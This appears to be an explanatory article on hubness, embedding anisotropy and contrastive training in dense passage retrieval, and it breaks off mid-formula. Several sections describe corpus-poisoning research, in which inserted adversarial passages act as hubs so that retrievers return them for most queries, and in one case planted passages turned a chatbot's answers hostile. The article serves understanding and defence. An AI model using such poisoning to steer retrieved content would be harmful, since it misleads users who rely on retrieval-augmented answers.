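# Hubness and embedding anisotropy: why a few passages can match many queries in dense retrieval

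## How dense retrieval ranks passages, and how hubs are counted

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning instead of by shared words. A trained neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into a list of numbers called its embedding. The system turns a query into a list of the same length and returns the passages whose embeddings are nearest to it. Search engines and many chat systems that look up documents before answering work this way. A few embeddings can be near a great many others, which is called hubness. Learned embeddings also often crowd into part of the embedding space, which is called anisotropy.

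Both properties are relevant to a result in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). They added one specially composed passage to a collection of 2.6 million and tested it on questions that had not been used to compose it. With the Contriever retriever, the passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of the questions. With another retriever, DPR, a passage composed against it by the same method appeared in the top 20 for 0.0%. Both retrievers score passages by the same formula, so the formula alone cannot explain the difference.

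### From text to a ranked list

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), a system built to find Wikipedia passages that answer factual questions. It searches the English Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. One encoder turns passages into vectors, and a second, with separate weights, does the same for questions. Both start from the language model BERT and produce vectors of 768 numbers. The two are trained together so that a question's vector is closer to that of a relevant passage than to those of irrelevant ones.

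Before any question arrives, the passage encoder converts the whole collection into vectors, which the system stores in an index. When a question comes in, the system encodes only that question and searches the index for the k passages most similar to it, called the top k. In DPR, k is typically between 20 and 100. The search is fast because each similarity score depends only on the question vector and a stored passage vector. If a network had to process the question and each passage together, it would have to run millions of times per question.

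This lets dense retrieval match texts that share few words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. On Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries used for the two figures above, DPR placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method.

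### Dot product and cosine similarity

DPR and Contriever measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which is the dot product after both vectors have been scaled to length 1. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, while the dot product also depends on their lengths. *ProGRank* (2026), a proposed defence against inserted passages, defines its retrieval score as cosine similarity.

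A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The query is q = (1, 0), and the two passages are a = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and b = (3, 4), which has length 5.

- The dot product of q with a is 0.8, and with b it is 3, so b ranks first.
- The cosine of q with a is 0.8, and with b it is 3/5 = 0.6, so a ranks first.

Doubling b to (6, 8) raises its dot product with q to 6 and leaves its cosine at 0.6. A long vector therefore has an advantage under the dot product for every query on its own side of the space, even if the two are only loosely related. For a query on the far side, such as (−1, 0), extra length lowers the score, from −3 for b to −6 for the doubled b. The length of the query never affects the order of the results, because it multiplies every passage's score by the same amount.

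### k-occurrence, hubs and antihubs

Retrieval results are normally read one query at a time, but hubness is studied by counting how many queries return each passage. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, named this count the k-occurrence, N_k(x), and defined it as the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. In their setting, every point is both a query and an item to be retrieved. Retrieval keeps queries and items in separate sets, so *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), a work on finding videos from text, defines N_k(x) as the number of queries that have item x among their k nearest.

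A hub is a point with an unusually high k-occurrence, and an antihub is a point with a very low one. Radovanović and colleagues use "antihub" for points that appear in very few or no neighbour lists, while Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, use it only for points that appear in none. The broader definition is more useful for large collections, though published percentages of antihubs generally count only points with a k-occurrence of zero.

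The counting is easy to do by hand. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, so each can be described by its direction in degrees, and a smaller angle between two vectors means a higher cosine. Passage A points at 0°, B at 45°, C at 90° and D at 180°. Five queries point at 30°, 40°, 50°, 60° and 80°.

| Query | Nearest passage | Second nearest | Cosine with the second nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
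| q1 (30°) | B, 15° away | A, 30° away | 0.87 |
| q2 (40°) | B, 5° away | A, 40° away | 0.77 |
| q3 (50°) | B, 5° away | C, 40° away | 0.77 |
| q4 (60°) | B, 15° away | C, 30° away | 0.87 |
| q5 (80°) | C, 10° away | B, 35° away | 0.82 |

For k = 1, the counts come from the second column, and N_1 is 0 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. For k = 2, both neighbour columns count, and N_2 is 2 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D. B is the hub because it is the first result for four of the five queries and among the first two for all of them. D is an antihub at both values of k, but A is an antihub only at k = 1, so a claim about hubs is incomplete without the value of k.

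The N_1 counts add up to 5 and the N_2 counts to 10. They could not have done otherwise. Each query fills exactly k places, so the k-occurrences of all passages together must equal k times the number of queries, and the average is

average N_k = k × (number of queries) ÷ (number of passages).

Here that gives 1.25 for k = 1 and 2.5 for k = 2. Changing the encoder, the similarity measure or the text of the passages can't change this average. It can only change which passages fill the top-k places, so each extra place a hub takes leaves one fewer for the other passages.

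### Measuring the unevenness

Because the average doesn't measure hubness, researchers usually use the skewness of N_k, which measures how lopsided the counts are. Radovanović and colleagues use the standard definition, which is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A skewness of zero means a symmetric spread, while a positive value means a long right tail, with many low counts and a few very high ones. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains the intuition for points that search among themselves. If neighbour relations are mostly mutual, most points appear in about k lists and the counts are spread symmetrically around k. Hubs appear in many more lists, which lengthens the right tail.

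In the worked example, the skewness of N_1 is about 0.96. The skewness of N_2 is exactly 0, even though B appears in every list, because the counts 0, 2, 3 and 5 are symmetric around their mean of 2.5. With so few passages, the mean is half the maximum possible count, so the counts cannot form a long tail. The maximum possible skewness also grows with the size of the collection. For n passages it is (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which is about 1.15 for four passages and about 316 for 100,000. Skewness values from collections of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

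Two simpler figures help interpret it, and *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, reports both. The first is the share of points with a k-occurrence of zero. The second is the average k-occurrence of the most popular 1% of points, divided by the average for all points.

Several figures describe hubness better than one. *MINER* (2026) reports an image search with 8,231 text queries, 3,248 images and k = 10, so each image appeared about 25 times on average. The most popular image appeared 212 times, the skewness of the counts was 2.35, and 1.6% of the images never appeared. That percentage is small, but practically no image would have been left out if the places had been assigned at random.

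Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *HypRAG*, reversed the proportions, counting hubs among 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries and passages, with 6,980 queries and again k = 10. For a conventional encoder they found a skewness of 71.3, with 74.3% of the passages never retrieved. They call this severe hubness, and the skewness supports that description. However, many passages would have gone unretrieved even without hubness. The top-10 results had only 69,800 places for 100,000 passages, an average of 0.7 each, so at least 30% had to be left out, and a random allocation would have left out about half. Only the excess over one half needs to be explained by the geometry of the embeddings. Another of their encoders, which summarised each passage by a single token's vector, left out 97.45%, so the places for all 6,980 queries went to some 2,550 passages.

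Vector length can also produce hubs. *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021) describes a system that identifies the grammatical links in a sentence by finding similar links in its training data. Under the dot product, one ordinary training link was among the ten nearest for 19,407 of 25,148 queries (77%). Cosine similarity, which ignores length, tended to suppress such hubs. This suggests that length is a likely cause, although the paper leaves a closer analysis for future work.

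### Inserted passages and the retrieval threshold

Corpus poisoning is the deliberate counterpart. Someone inserts passages into the searched collection so that the retriever will return them, without changing the model. Zhong and colleagues distinguish this from data poisoning, which tampers with training examples, and consider corpus poisoning realistic wherever the public can write to the collection, as on Wikipedia or Reddit. An inserted passage made to be near many queries at once is an adversarial hub. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), which studies content that retrievers overlook, attributes both passages accidentally hidden by training and passages designed to be found to the same mechanism, in which embedding geometry, and not relevance alone, determines what the retriever returns.

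A language model that answers from retrieved passages generally uses them as if they were reliable, so *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) treats poisoning the collection as a direct attack on the answer. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) added ten hostile passages to the text of the Harry Potter books in a chat application. At least one of these passages reached the model for 65% of 20 questions about the main character, and 35% of the answers were negative about him, compared with none before the passages were added.

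The usual measure of such an attack is the success rate at k, the share of test queries with at least one inserted passage in their top k results. Zhong and colleagues set k at 20. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also uses 20 for newer retrievers built on large language models, while Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly use 10, the length of a typical first page of search results. Rates at different k are not directly comparable, because the rate can rise but not fall as k increases.

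When an attacker inserts a single passage, the attack's success rate is that passage's k-occurrence divided by the number of queries, so it also measures how strong a hub the passage is. On Contriever, the inserted passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of queries. The average passage in a collection of 2.6 million appears in the top 20 for about 0.0008% of queries, so the inserted one appeared roughly 110,000 times as often.

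Whether a passage gets into one particular list comes down to a single comparison. Ben-Tov and Sharif write it with what may be called the query's retrieval threshold, the similarity between the query and its k-th best genuine passage:

**An inserted passage is retrieved when its similarity to the query exceeds the query's retrieval threshold.**

The rule also applies when several passages are inserted at once. If the inserted passage most similar to the query scores above the threshold, at most k − 1 genuine passages can rank above it, so it is in the top k.

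In the worked example with k = 2, the thresholds are the cosines in the last column of the table, which range from 0.77 to 0.87. A fifth passage, E, added at 56° has cosines of 0.90, 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.91 with the five queries. Each is above the corresponding threshold, so E's success rate at 2 is 100%. At k = 1, the thresholds are the cosines between each query and its nearest original passage, which range from 0.97 to almost 1. E exceeds only the threshold for q4, so its success rate is 20%. The accounting identity still holds at k = 2, since E takes five of the ten places, while A loses both of its places, C loses two of its three, and B loses one.

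The threshold depends on both the query and the genuine collection. It is high when many passages are close to the query and low when the collection barely covers the query's topic, so the same inserted vector can succeed in one collection and fail in another. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who cannot read the collection. Such an attacker does not know the thresholds and can only try to make the similarities as high as possible. For a passage aimed at all queries at once, success depends on whether a single point in the embedding space is close enough to most of them, and whether some text has an embedding at that point.

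## The discovery of hubs and why central points become them (1998–2013)

Researchers first noticed hubs in voice recognition and music search, where the same few speakers or songs kept turning up in the errors. A general explanation appeared more than ten years later.

### Voices and songs that match too often

A speaker verification system stores a model of each enrolled person's voice. When someone claims an identity, the system scores their speech against the stored model for that identity and accepts the claim if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, gave animal names to the speakers who caused problems for these systems. Lambs are easy to imitate, so their stored models match the speech of unusually many other people. Wolves are good at imitating, so the system often accepts their speech as someone else's.

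To find out whether such speakers exist, they used recordings from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 1998 evaluation. The official evaluation compared each recording with only ten voice models, which gave 4,763 comparisons between different speakers in the subset they studied. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its own system on all the pairings, raising the number to 399,462. If individual speakers made no difference, their average scores should have differed only by chance. The tests rejected that assumption at the 1% level for both lambs and wolves. Doddington and colleagues still expected a continuum rather than distinct classes of people, and warned that part of the effect might come from something else, such as the type of phone each speaker used.

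In retrieval terms, the stored voice model is the item and the recording is the query. A lamb therefore corresponds to a hub, and a wolf to a query that matches many items. The tendencies to be a lamb and to be a wolf were only mildly correlated, at about 0.26. The parallel with hubs is loose because the system applied a fixed threshold instead of ranking the models in a top-k list.

Aucouturier and Pachet (2008), in *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives*, studied music search systems that rank songs by how similar their overall sound is. These systems cut a recording into frames of about 50 milliseconds, describe each frame by some 20 numbers, fit a statistical model to all the frames of a song, and compare the models of different songs. In a collection of 15,460 popular titles, they counted how often each song was among the 100 nearest neighbours of the others. The average is necessarily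 about 100. "En Route Pour la Joie" by the French band Noir Désir appeared 4,090 times, so it was a close match for more than a quarter of the collection.

Aucouturier and Pachet defined a hub more narrowly than later authors did. A song had to appear in many neighbour lists, and most of those appearances had to be wrong. They pointed out that "A Hard Day's Night" might really sound like much 1960s pop, so in a collection dominated by such music it could correctly appear in many neighbour lists. A count of k-occurrences alone can't distinguish such a song from a hub as they defined it.

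They varied the system to find the cause. Hubs appeared with every type of model they tried, but a song that was a hub under one algorithm was not necessarily a hub under another. They then searched among 15,460 single frames instead of whole songs. The most popular frame appeared in about 500 lists, less than an eighth of the count for the most popular song. They concluded that hubs came from how the models combined many frames, not from how each frame was described. High dimensionality could also explain the result, since describing a whole song model takes far more numbers than the 20 that describe a frame. Berenzweig's 2007 thesis on music retrieval named high dimensionality as a cause, but according to Radovanović and colleagues, it did not explain how high dimensionality produces hubs.

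### When all distances become similar

Another line of research concerned what "nearest neighbour" means when every point in a collection is almost equally far from the query, an effect called distance concentration. Radovanović and colleagues cite Beyer and colleagues (1999) for both the question and the effect.

Lopez Fune (2026) gives a short derivation in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of d contributions, one for each coordinate. If the contributions are independent and similar in size, the average distance grows like √d while the standard deviation of the distances stays about the same, so the spread relative to the average shrinks like 1/√d.

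For example, when points' coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distances between points is nearly a quarter of the average distance in 10 dimensions and less than 3% of it in 768. For a typical query among a million such points, the farthest point is about nine times as far away as the nearest in 10 dimensions, but only about 1.2 times as far in 768.

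When distances concentrate, a small disturbance can change the ranking of points that are almost equally far from a query. Concentration alone does not produce hubs, because different queries could still have different nearest points. Hubs form only when the same points are slightly closer than the rest to many queries. These small differences matter more when all distances are similar, which is why Radovanović and colleagues treat concentration and hubness as related but distinct.

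### Hubness in random and real data

In their 2009 conference paper *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović first studied hubness as a general effect of dimension. Their longer 2010 paper, *Hubs in Space*, added more experiments and a theoretical account.

The basic experiment used 10,000 random points, with each coordinate drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in one version and from a normal distribution in the other. Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of the others and measured its distance from the centroid of the data. The results for Euclidean distance were as follows:

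| Dimensions | Skewness of N_5, uniform data | Correlation of N_5 with distance to the centroid, uniform data | Skewness of N_5, normal data | Correlation of N_5 with distance to the centroid, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions the counts were nearly symmetric, and a point's position had almost no effect on its count. In 20 dimensions the points near the centroid already had the highest counts. The number of points and k stayed the same, so the skewness values in each column are directly comparable.

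They then examined 50 real data sets, including medical measurements, gene activity data and texts represented by word counts. Across these sets, the correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness of N_10 was 0.62. It rose to 0.80 when they instead used an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of coordinates that can account for the distances between the points. For example, a set of 253 ovarian cancer samples had 15,154 measurements per sample, but its estimated intrinsic dimension was about 10 and its skewness only 0.76.

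These correlations compare data sets of very different sizes, and size affects skewness. To avoid that problem, Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values within each column of a data set. Each column kept its distribution but lost its relation to the others, so the intrinsic dimension rose to the full number of columns. The skewness of the ovarian data rose from 0.76 to 3.77. In a set of 2,000 handwritten digits, each described by 216 features, it rose from 0.83 to 5.49. Skewness increased in most of the high-dimensional sets. One exception was a collection of 2,000 film reviews, which had the highest skewness of all 50 sets, where shuffling lowered it from 8.80 to 7.25. Intrinsic dimension therefore explains much of the variation in skewness, but not the most extreme case.

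The same distinction explains what happened when they compressed the data. Principal component analysis replaces the original coordinates with a smaller number that preserve as much of the variance as possible. On three real data sets, the skewness hardly changed until only a small percentage of the coordinates remained, and then it dropped suddenly. On random uniform data, where every coordinate carries independent information, the skewness fell steadily from the start. Embeddings with 768 coordinates can likewise have a much lower intrinsic dimension, so the number of coordinates is a poor guide to how much hubness to expect.

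Real data also tend to form clusters, each with its own centroid. For the handwritten digits, the correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the overall centroid was only −0.11, compared with −0.69 for its distance from the centroid of the nearest cluster. For the film reviews, the figures were closer, at −0.60 and −0.74. Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters to make the second correlation as strong as possible, which favours the cluster explanation somewhat. Still, the gap for the digits is large, and most of the other data sets also show a stronger correlation with distance from the cluster centroid. Hubs in clustered data are usually close to the centre of their own cluster.

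### Why the centre wins under Euclidean distance

Standard normal data make it possible to work out the advantage of a central position. All d coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the centre is the origin. The squared Euclidean distance between a query q and an item x is

|q − x|² = |q|² + |x|² − 2 q·x,

where |x| is the length of x and q·x is the dot product. The term |q|² is the same for every item. An item can therefore be close to the query in two ways: by being short, or by having a large dot product with it.

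Each squared coordinate averages 1, so a typical point has a squared length of about d. The squared distance from a typical query to an item at the centre is therefore also about d, because that item has length 0. The squared distance to another random point is about 2d, because dot products between random points average zero.

This two-to-one advantage exists in every dimension, but the centre becomes a hub only in high dimensions. To be a query's nearest neighbour, it must be closer to the query than every other point, not just a typical one. A point of typical length is closer to the query than the centre is if 2 q·x exceeds d. The standard deviation of 2 q·x is about 2√d, so the point needs a value √d/2 standard deviations above average. In 10 dimensions this is 1.6 standard deviations, which many points reach. In 768 dimensions it is 13.9, whereas the highest value among a million random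 points is usually about 4.8.

The next table gives the squared distances for a typical query and a million points. The figures for the nearest point also account for the points' different vector lengths.

| Squared distance from the query | d = 10 | d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| To the centre | 10 | 768 |
| To a typical point | 20 | 1,536 |
| To the nearest of a million points | about 0.9 | about 1,230 |

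In 10 dimensions, about 75,000 of the million points are closer to the query than the centre is, so an item placed at the centre would not come near the top 20. In 768 dimensions there are almost certainly no closer points, so the item would rank first. The expected number of closer points falls below one at a little over 90 dimensions. A larger collection makes a closer point more likely, but in 768 dimensions it would take around 10^42 points before a typical query had a neighbour closer than the centre.

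No genuine data point lies at the centre of such a space. Even the most central of a million points has a squared length of about 600, compared with 768 for a typical point. This difference is enough to make it a hub, because its squared distance from a typical query averages about 1,360 instead of 1,536. It is the nearest neighbour of a few thousand points, whereas the average point is the nearest neighbour of one. An inserted item need not follow the distribution of the data, so it can occupy the empty centre and be the nearest neighbour of even more points. Researchers tested this idea with images and vectors from 2022 onwards, and a theorem about centroids followed in 2026.

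Radovanović and colleagues proved a related result about pairs of points in normally distributed data. They took two points no farther from the centre than average, with one closer to it than the other by a fixed number of standard deviations. As the dimension d grows, both points' average distances to the rest of the data increase, but the more central point's increases more slowly, so the gap between them widens. The proof covers only average distances, and they left connecting it to the skewness of N_k for future work.

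An older theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985), which they restate, does cover nearest-neighbour counts, but only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The result depends on whether a coordinate value close to one random value also tends to be close to another, as values near the mean do. The correlation between the two squared differences measures this tendency, and it is 1/4 for standard normal data. Whenever the correlation is positive, the typical N_1 falls to zero while its variance grows without limit, so nearly all points are antihubs and a few hubs take almost all the nearest-neighbour places. If the correlation is zero, the counts vary only by chance and there is no hubness.

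The theorem takes the number of dimensions to infinity first, then the number of points. In the settings that mathematicians had studied, hubness disappeared when they reversed the order. The order matters because, as the calculation above shows, adding enough points with d fixed will always put some neighbour closer to the query than the centre is. No real collection has nearly enough points for this to happen in 768 independent dimensions, but even a small collection has enough if the data has an intrinsic dimension of 10.

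### Dot products, cosines and the sphere

Central points have an advantage under Euclidean distance because the |x|² term in its formula penalises long vectors. DPR and Contriever rank passages by the dot product alone, so short vectors have no such advantage. An item at the origin, the best position under Euclidean distance, has a dot product of exactly 0 with every query. Among a million standard normal points, about half would have a positive dot product with a given query and rank above that item.

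Cosine similarity also removes the advantage, because it depends only on direction. If all vectors have length 1, they lie on the surface of a sphere, and the squared Euclidean distance, 2 − 2 q·x, gives the same ranking as the cosine. When the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, none is more central than any other, because rotating the sphere can move any point to the position of any other without changing the distribution.

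In their first experiment, Radovanović and colleagues found that with cosine distance, the uniform data produced hubs and the normal data did not. The uniform points had coordinates between 0 and 1, so they were all on the same side of the origin and their average was far from it. The normal points were centred on the origin, and their directions were spread evenly.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, generated standard normal points at three increasing dimensions and measured the skewness of N_10 before and after scaling all the vectors to length 1. The skewness was −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 before scaling, and 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37 after. Distances also concentrate on the sphere, so the experiment confirms that concentration can occur with almost no hubness.

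For a hub to form under cosine similarity or the dot product, the queries must favour some direction. Averaging the dot product of an item x over all queries gives

average of q·x = q̄·x,

where q̄ is the centroid of the queries. If q̄ is zero, every item has an average score of zero, wherever it is. If the queries have a mean offset, items that point in the direction of q̄ score above average. With unit vectors the highest possible average is the length of q̄. Under the dot product there is no upper limit, since a longer item in that direction scores higher still.

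Even a small offset can make a central item rank first. Suppose that a million items and the queries are unit vectors in 768 dimensions. Without an offset, the cosine between a query and its nearest item is about 0.17. Now suppose that all the vectors share an offset of length a and are otherwise spread evenly. A query's cosine with an item in the direction of the offset is a, and its cosine with the nearest other item is about a² + 0.17(1 − a²). The central item ranks first once a exceeds about 0.2, which corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.04 between random pairs.

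In real collections, the passages relevant to a question are much closer to it than random vectors would be, so its retrieval threshold is higher. The calculation shows how little it takes to create a central direction, but it can't predict how well an attack on a real retriever would work.

Each cluster can have its own centre even if the offsets of different clusters cancel out overall. For example, medical questions may have one centroid and football questions another. An item near the medical centroid can then be a hub for medical questions but never be retrieved for other questions.

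Nielsen and Hansen found that real text embeddings are spread unevenly. They tested Sentence-BERT, a family of encoders that turn whole sentences into vectors. One model, trained with its embeddings scaled to length 1, still had a skewness of 8.79 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, so equal length alone does not prevent hubs. Four publicly available models had values between 6.61 and 11.53 on the same posts.

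The newsgroup values probably exaggerate the hubness of ordinary text. The collection contained 268 texts that were empty or consisted only of spaces. Before any correction, ten of these were neighbours of more than 100 texts each, while 252 had a k-occurrence of zero. Texts with identical embeddings are all at the same distance from a query, so a program that always breaks ties the same way would put the same ten in every list for k = 10. This would produce the same pattern even if the texts were not central. On a set of news articles and a set of questions and answers, the four public models had skewness values of only about 1.8 to 2.1. These values are well above the 0.37 found for points spread evenly over the sphere, and they probably better reflect the effect of the geometry.

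If a mean offset creates the central direction, subtracting that offset should reduce the number of hubs. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues proposed such a correction in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (2013).

### Density, boundaries and dimension

In *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?*, Low, Borgelt and colleagues (2013) questioned whether dimension causes hubness. They argued that hubs come from boundaries and density gradients in the data, where the data stop or thin out. On this account, much hubness would be an artifact of how researchers generate their test data.

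The evidence supports an important part of this objection, because high dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no boundary or density gradient, and they have almost no hubness in any dimension. The same is true of a torus, where a point that leaves on one side comes back on the other. Radovanović and colleagues list several such "centerless" settings themselves.

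Radovanović and colleagues also showed how a boundary gives data a centre. If points are scattered evenly through all of space and a cube is drawn around some of them, the probability that a point in the cube has its nearest neighbour outside it approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. If the data instead end at the faces of the cube, each point's nearest neighbour must be inside, and points closer to the middle are more likely to be that neighbour. The researchers therefore regard boundaries and central positions as two descriptions of the same thing.

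Density gradients are not enough to produce large hubs either, at least when the data points also serve as the queries. Normal data thin out from the centre in every dimension, yet with 10,000 points the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions and 19.21 in 100. Whatever the density, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. This limit grows exponentially with dimension, which leaves room for large hubs. On this evidence, density and boundaries determine where the centre is, but the number of points that can have a central point as their nearest neighbour depends on dimension.

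Lopez Fune found that hubness increased with dimension for seven different distributions, but this does not settle the dispute. All seven had independent coordinates, as in the earlier experiments, and none represented data without a boundary or a gradient. In *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs*, a paper on nearest-neighbour classification, Tomašev and Mladenić (2013) concede that high-dimensional data without boundaries need not have hubs, but add that such data are rare in applications.

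The objection is stronger for retrieval than these experiments suggest. The limits of 2, 5 and 11 apply only when every point is both a query and an item. Two points that share a nearest neighbour then can't be closer to each other than to that neighbour, which limits how many can fit around it. In retrieval, queries aren't candidates for each other's results, so any number of them can have the same nearest passage. In the worked example with passages A to D, B was the first result for four of five queries in a plane because most of the queries pointed in its direction and few other passages did. A retriever can therefore have hubs even in two dimensions if its queries are concentrated where its passages are sparse.

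## Anisotropic embeddings and the effect of contrastive training (2017–2026)

Researchers use "anisotropy" for two properties of embeddings that affect hubs differently. One is a shared direction, which lets hubs form under cosine similarity or the dot product.

### Mean offset and uneven covariance

The first meaning of anisotropy is a mean offset. If the average embedding μ is far from the origin, the embeddings point in similar directions, and two texts chosen at random look similar. The usual measure is the mean cosine of random pairs. For unit vectors it equals |μ|², so a mean cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an offset |μ| of about 0.84.

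When random vectors have a nonzero mean, adding dimensions does not bring their cosine similarity to zero. Lopez Fune generated random vectors with up to 10,000 coordinates from several distributions. If every coordinate has mean m and variance s², the cosine of a random pair approaches about m²/(m² + s²) as the dimension grows, which is 0.75 for one of these distributions, a Poisson with mean 3. After Lopez Fune subtracted each coordinate's mean and rescaled the coordinates, the cosines fell towards zero as the dimension grew.

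The second meaning is an uneven covariance. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the embeddings spread around their mean, and its eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions of that spread. The effective dimension summarises them:

effective dimension = tr(Σ)² ÷ tr(Σ²).

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. If all 768 directions have equal variance, the effective dimension is 768. If one direction has half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 4. After the offset is removed, the cosines of random pairs typically deviate from zero by about one divided by the square root of the effective dimension.

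An embedding space can have either property without the other:

| Unit vectors in 768 dimensions | Mean cosine | Typical deviation from the mean cosine | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, no offset | 0 | 0.04 | 768 |
| Offset of 0.84, even spread around it | 0.70 | 0.01 | 767 |
| No offset, half the variance in one direction | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

Other measures of covariance can give very different numbers. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of 27 models on 11 retrieval datasets using the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances. The effective rank in the last row of the table would be about 55 instead of 4, because this measure gives more weight to the many small variances.

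They also used IsoScore, which ignores the offset and estimates the share of available dimensions that the embeddings use. Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower IsoScore. These results are compatible because effective rank is closer to a number of directions than to a share of them. A model with 4,096 coordinates can use more directions than one with 384 and still use a smaller share.

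### How researchers found the two effects

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both properties in word2vec and GloVe, which assign each word one fixed vector. The length of the mean vector was up to half the average length of the word vectors. At half, random pairs of words have a mean cosine of about 0.25. After Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean, a few directions still had much more variance than the rest. Removing those directions as well improved performance on tests such as word similarity.

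Gao, He and colleagues (2019) proposed a cause of anisotropy in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. A language model predicts the next word by comparing a vector for the preceding text with a vector for every word in its vocabulary. Each training step raises the score of the word that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare word is almost always among the others, so training repeatedly pushes its vector away from the vectors for the preceding text. If those text vectors share a direction, the rare words' vectors all move the opposite way and end up in a narrow cone.

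In BERT and similar models, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 and found that the mean cosine between the vectors of random words was positive in almost every layer and close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. The mean cosine measures only the vectors' shared offset from the origin, so it does not show how many directions the vectors vary in around their mean.

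In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributed to such similarities, since a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. Between one and five coordinates, out of several hundred, often accounted for most of the total. Nielsen and Hansen describe these "rogue dimensions" as far from the origin and high in variance, with little influence on the model's decisions. Such dimensions combine an offset with uneven covariance. When Timkey and van Schijndel gave every coordinate a mean of zero and the same variance, the similarities matched human judgements better. A mean cosine near 1 can thus come from a few coordinates while the others still contain useful distinctions.

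Researchers disagree about whether transformers, the type of network behind all these models except ELMo, must develop an offset. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argued in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that they must. The paper reports high cosines in language models that read characters, where rare words should not have the effect that Gao and colleagues described, and in transformers trained on images and sound. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the embeddings of the larger Pythia models have almost no offset.

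The Pythia models show that a transformer need not have an offset. The evidence from characters, images and sound still shows that rare words can't be the only cause of offsets. Retrieval encoders generally start from a pretrained transformer, so many have an offset before retrieval training begins. Whether they keep it depends on the later training.

### Does anisotropy make embeddings worse?

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) tested the common assumption that anisotropy makes embeddings less useful. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* they applied several transformations that spread sentence embeddings more evenly, then grouped the texts by topic. This had little effect on the quality of the groups. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) found in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that making the covariance of embeddings more uneven during training often improved language models on classification tasks.

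Rottach and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the 27 models' retrieval results from the geometry of their embeddings, then tested it on datasets it had not seen. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual recall in the top 20, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order.

| Geometric measure used for the prediction | Correlation with actual recall |
|---|---|
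| Mean similarity of random pairs | 0.18 |
| IsoScore | 0.34 |
| Effective rank | 0.47 |
| All measures together | 0.70 |

The offset alone is a weak indicator of how well a model retrieves. Effective rank is a better indicator, but Rottach and colleagues note that it rises with the number of coordinates, and larger models have more of them, so its correlation with retrieval performance may partly reflect model size.

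A retriever with a large offset can still do well on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks give developers little reason to remove the offset. Models with large offsets also tend to be easier to attack, but this is only a correlation.

### Contrastive training

Most dense retrievers learn from pairs of a query and a matching passage. Contrastive training raises the similarity of each pair relative to the query's similarity with other passages. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss, which Madhu and colleagues also use. For a query qᵢ with matching passage pᵢ, it is

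Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(qᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, pⱼ)/τ) ].

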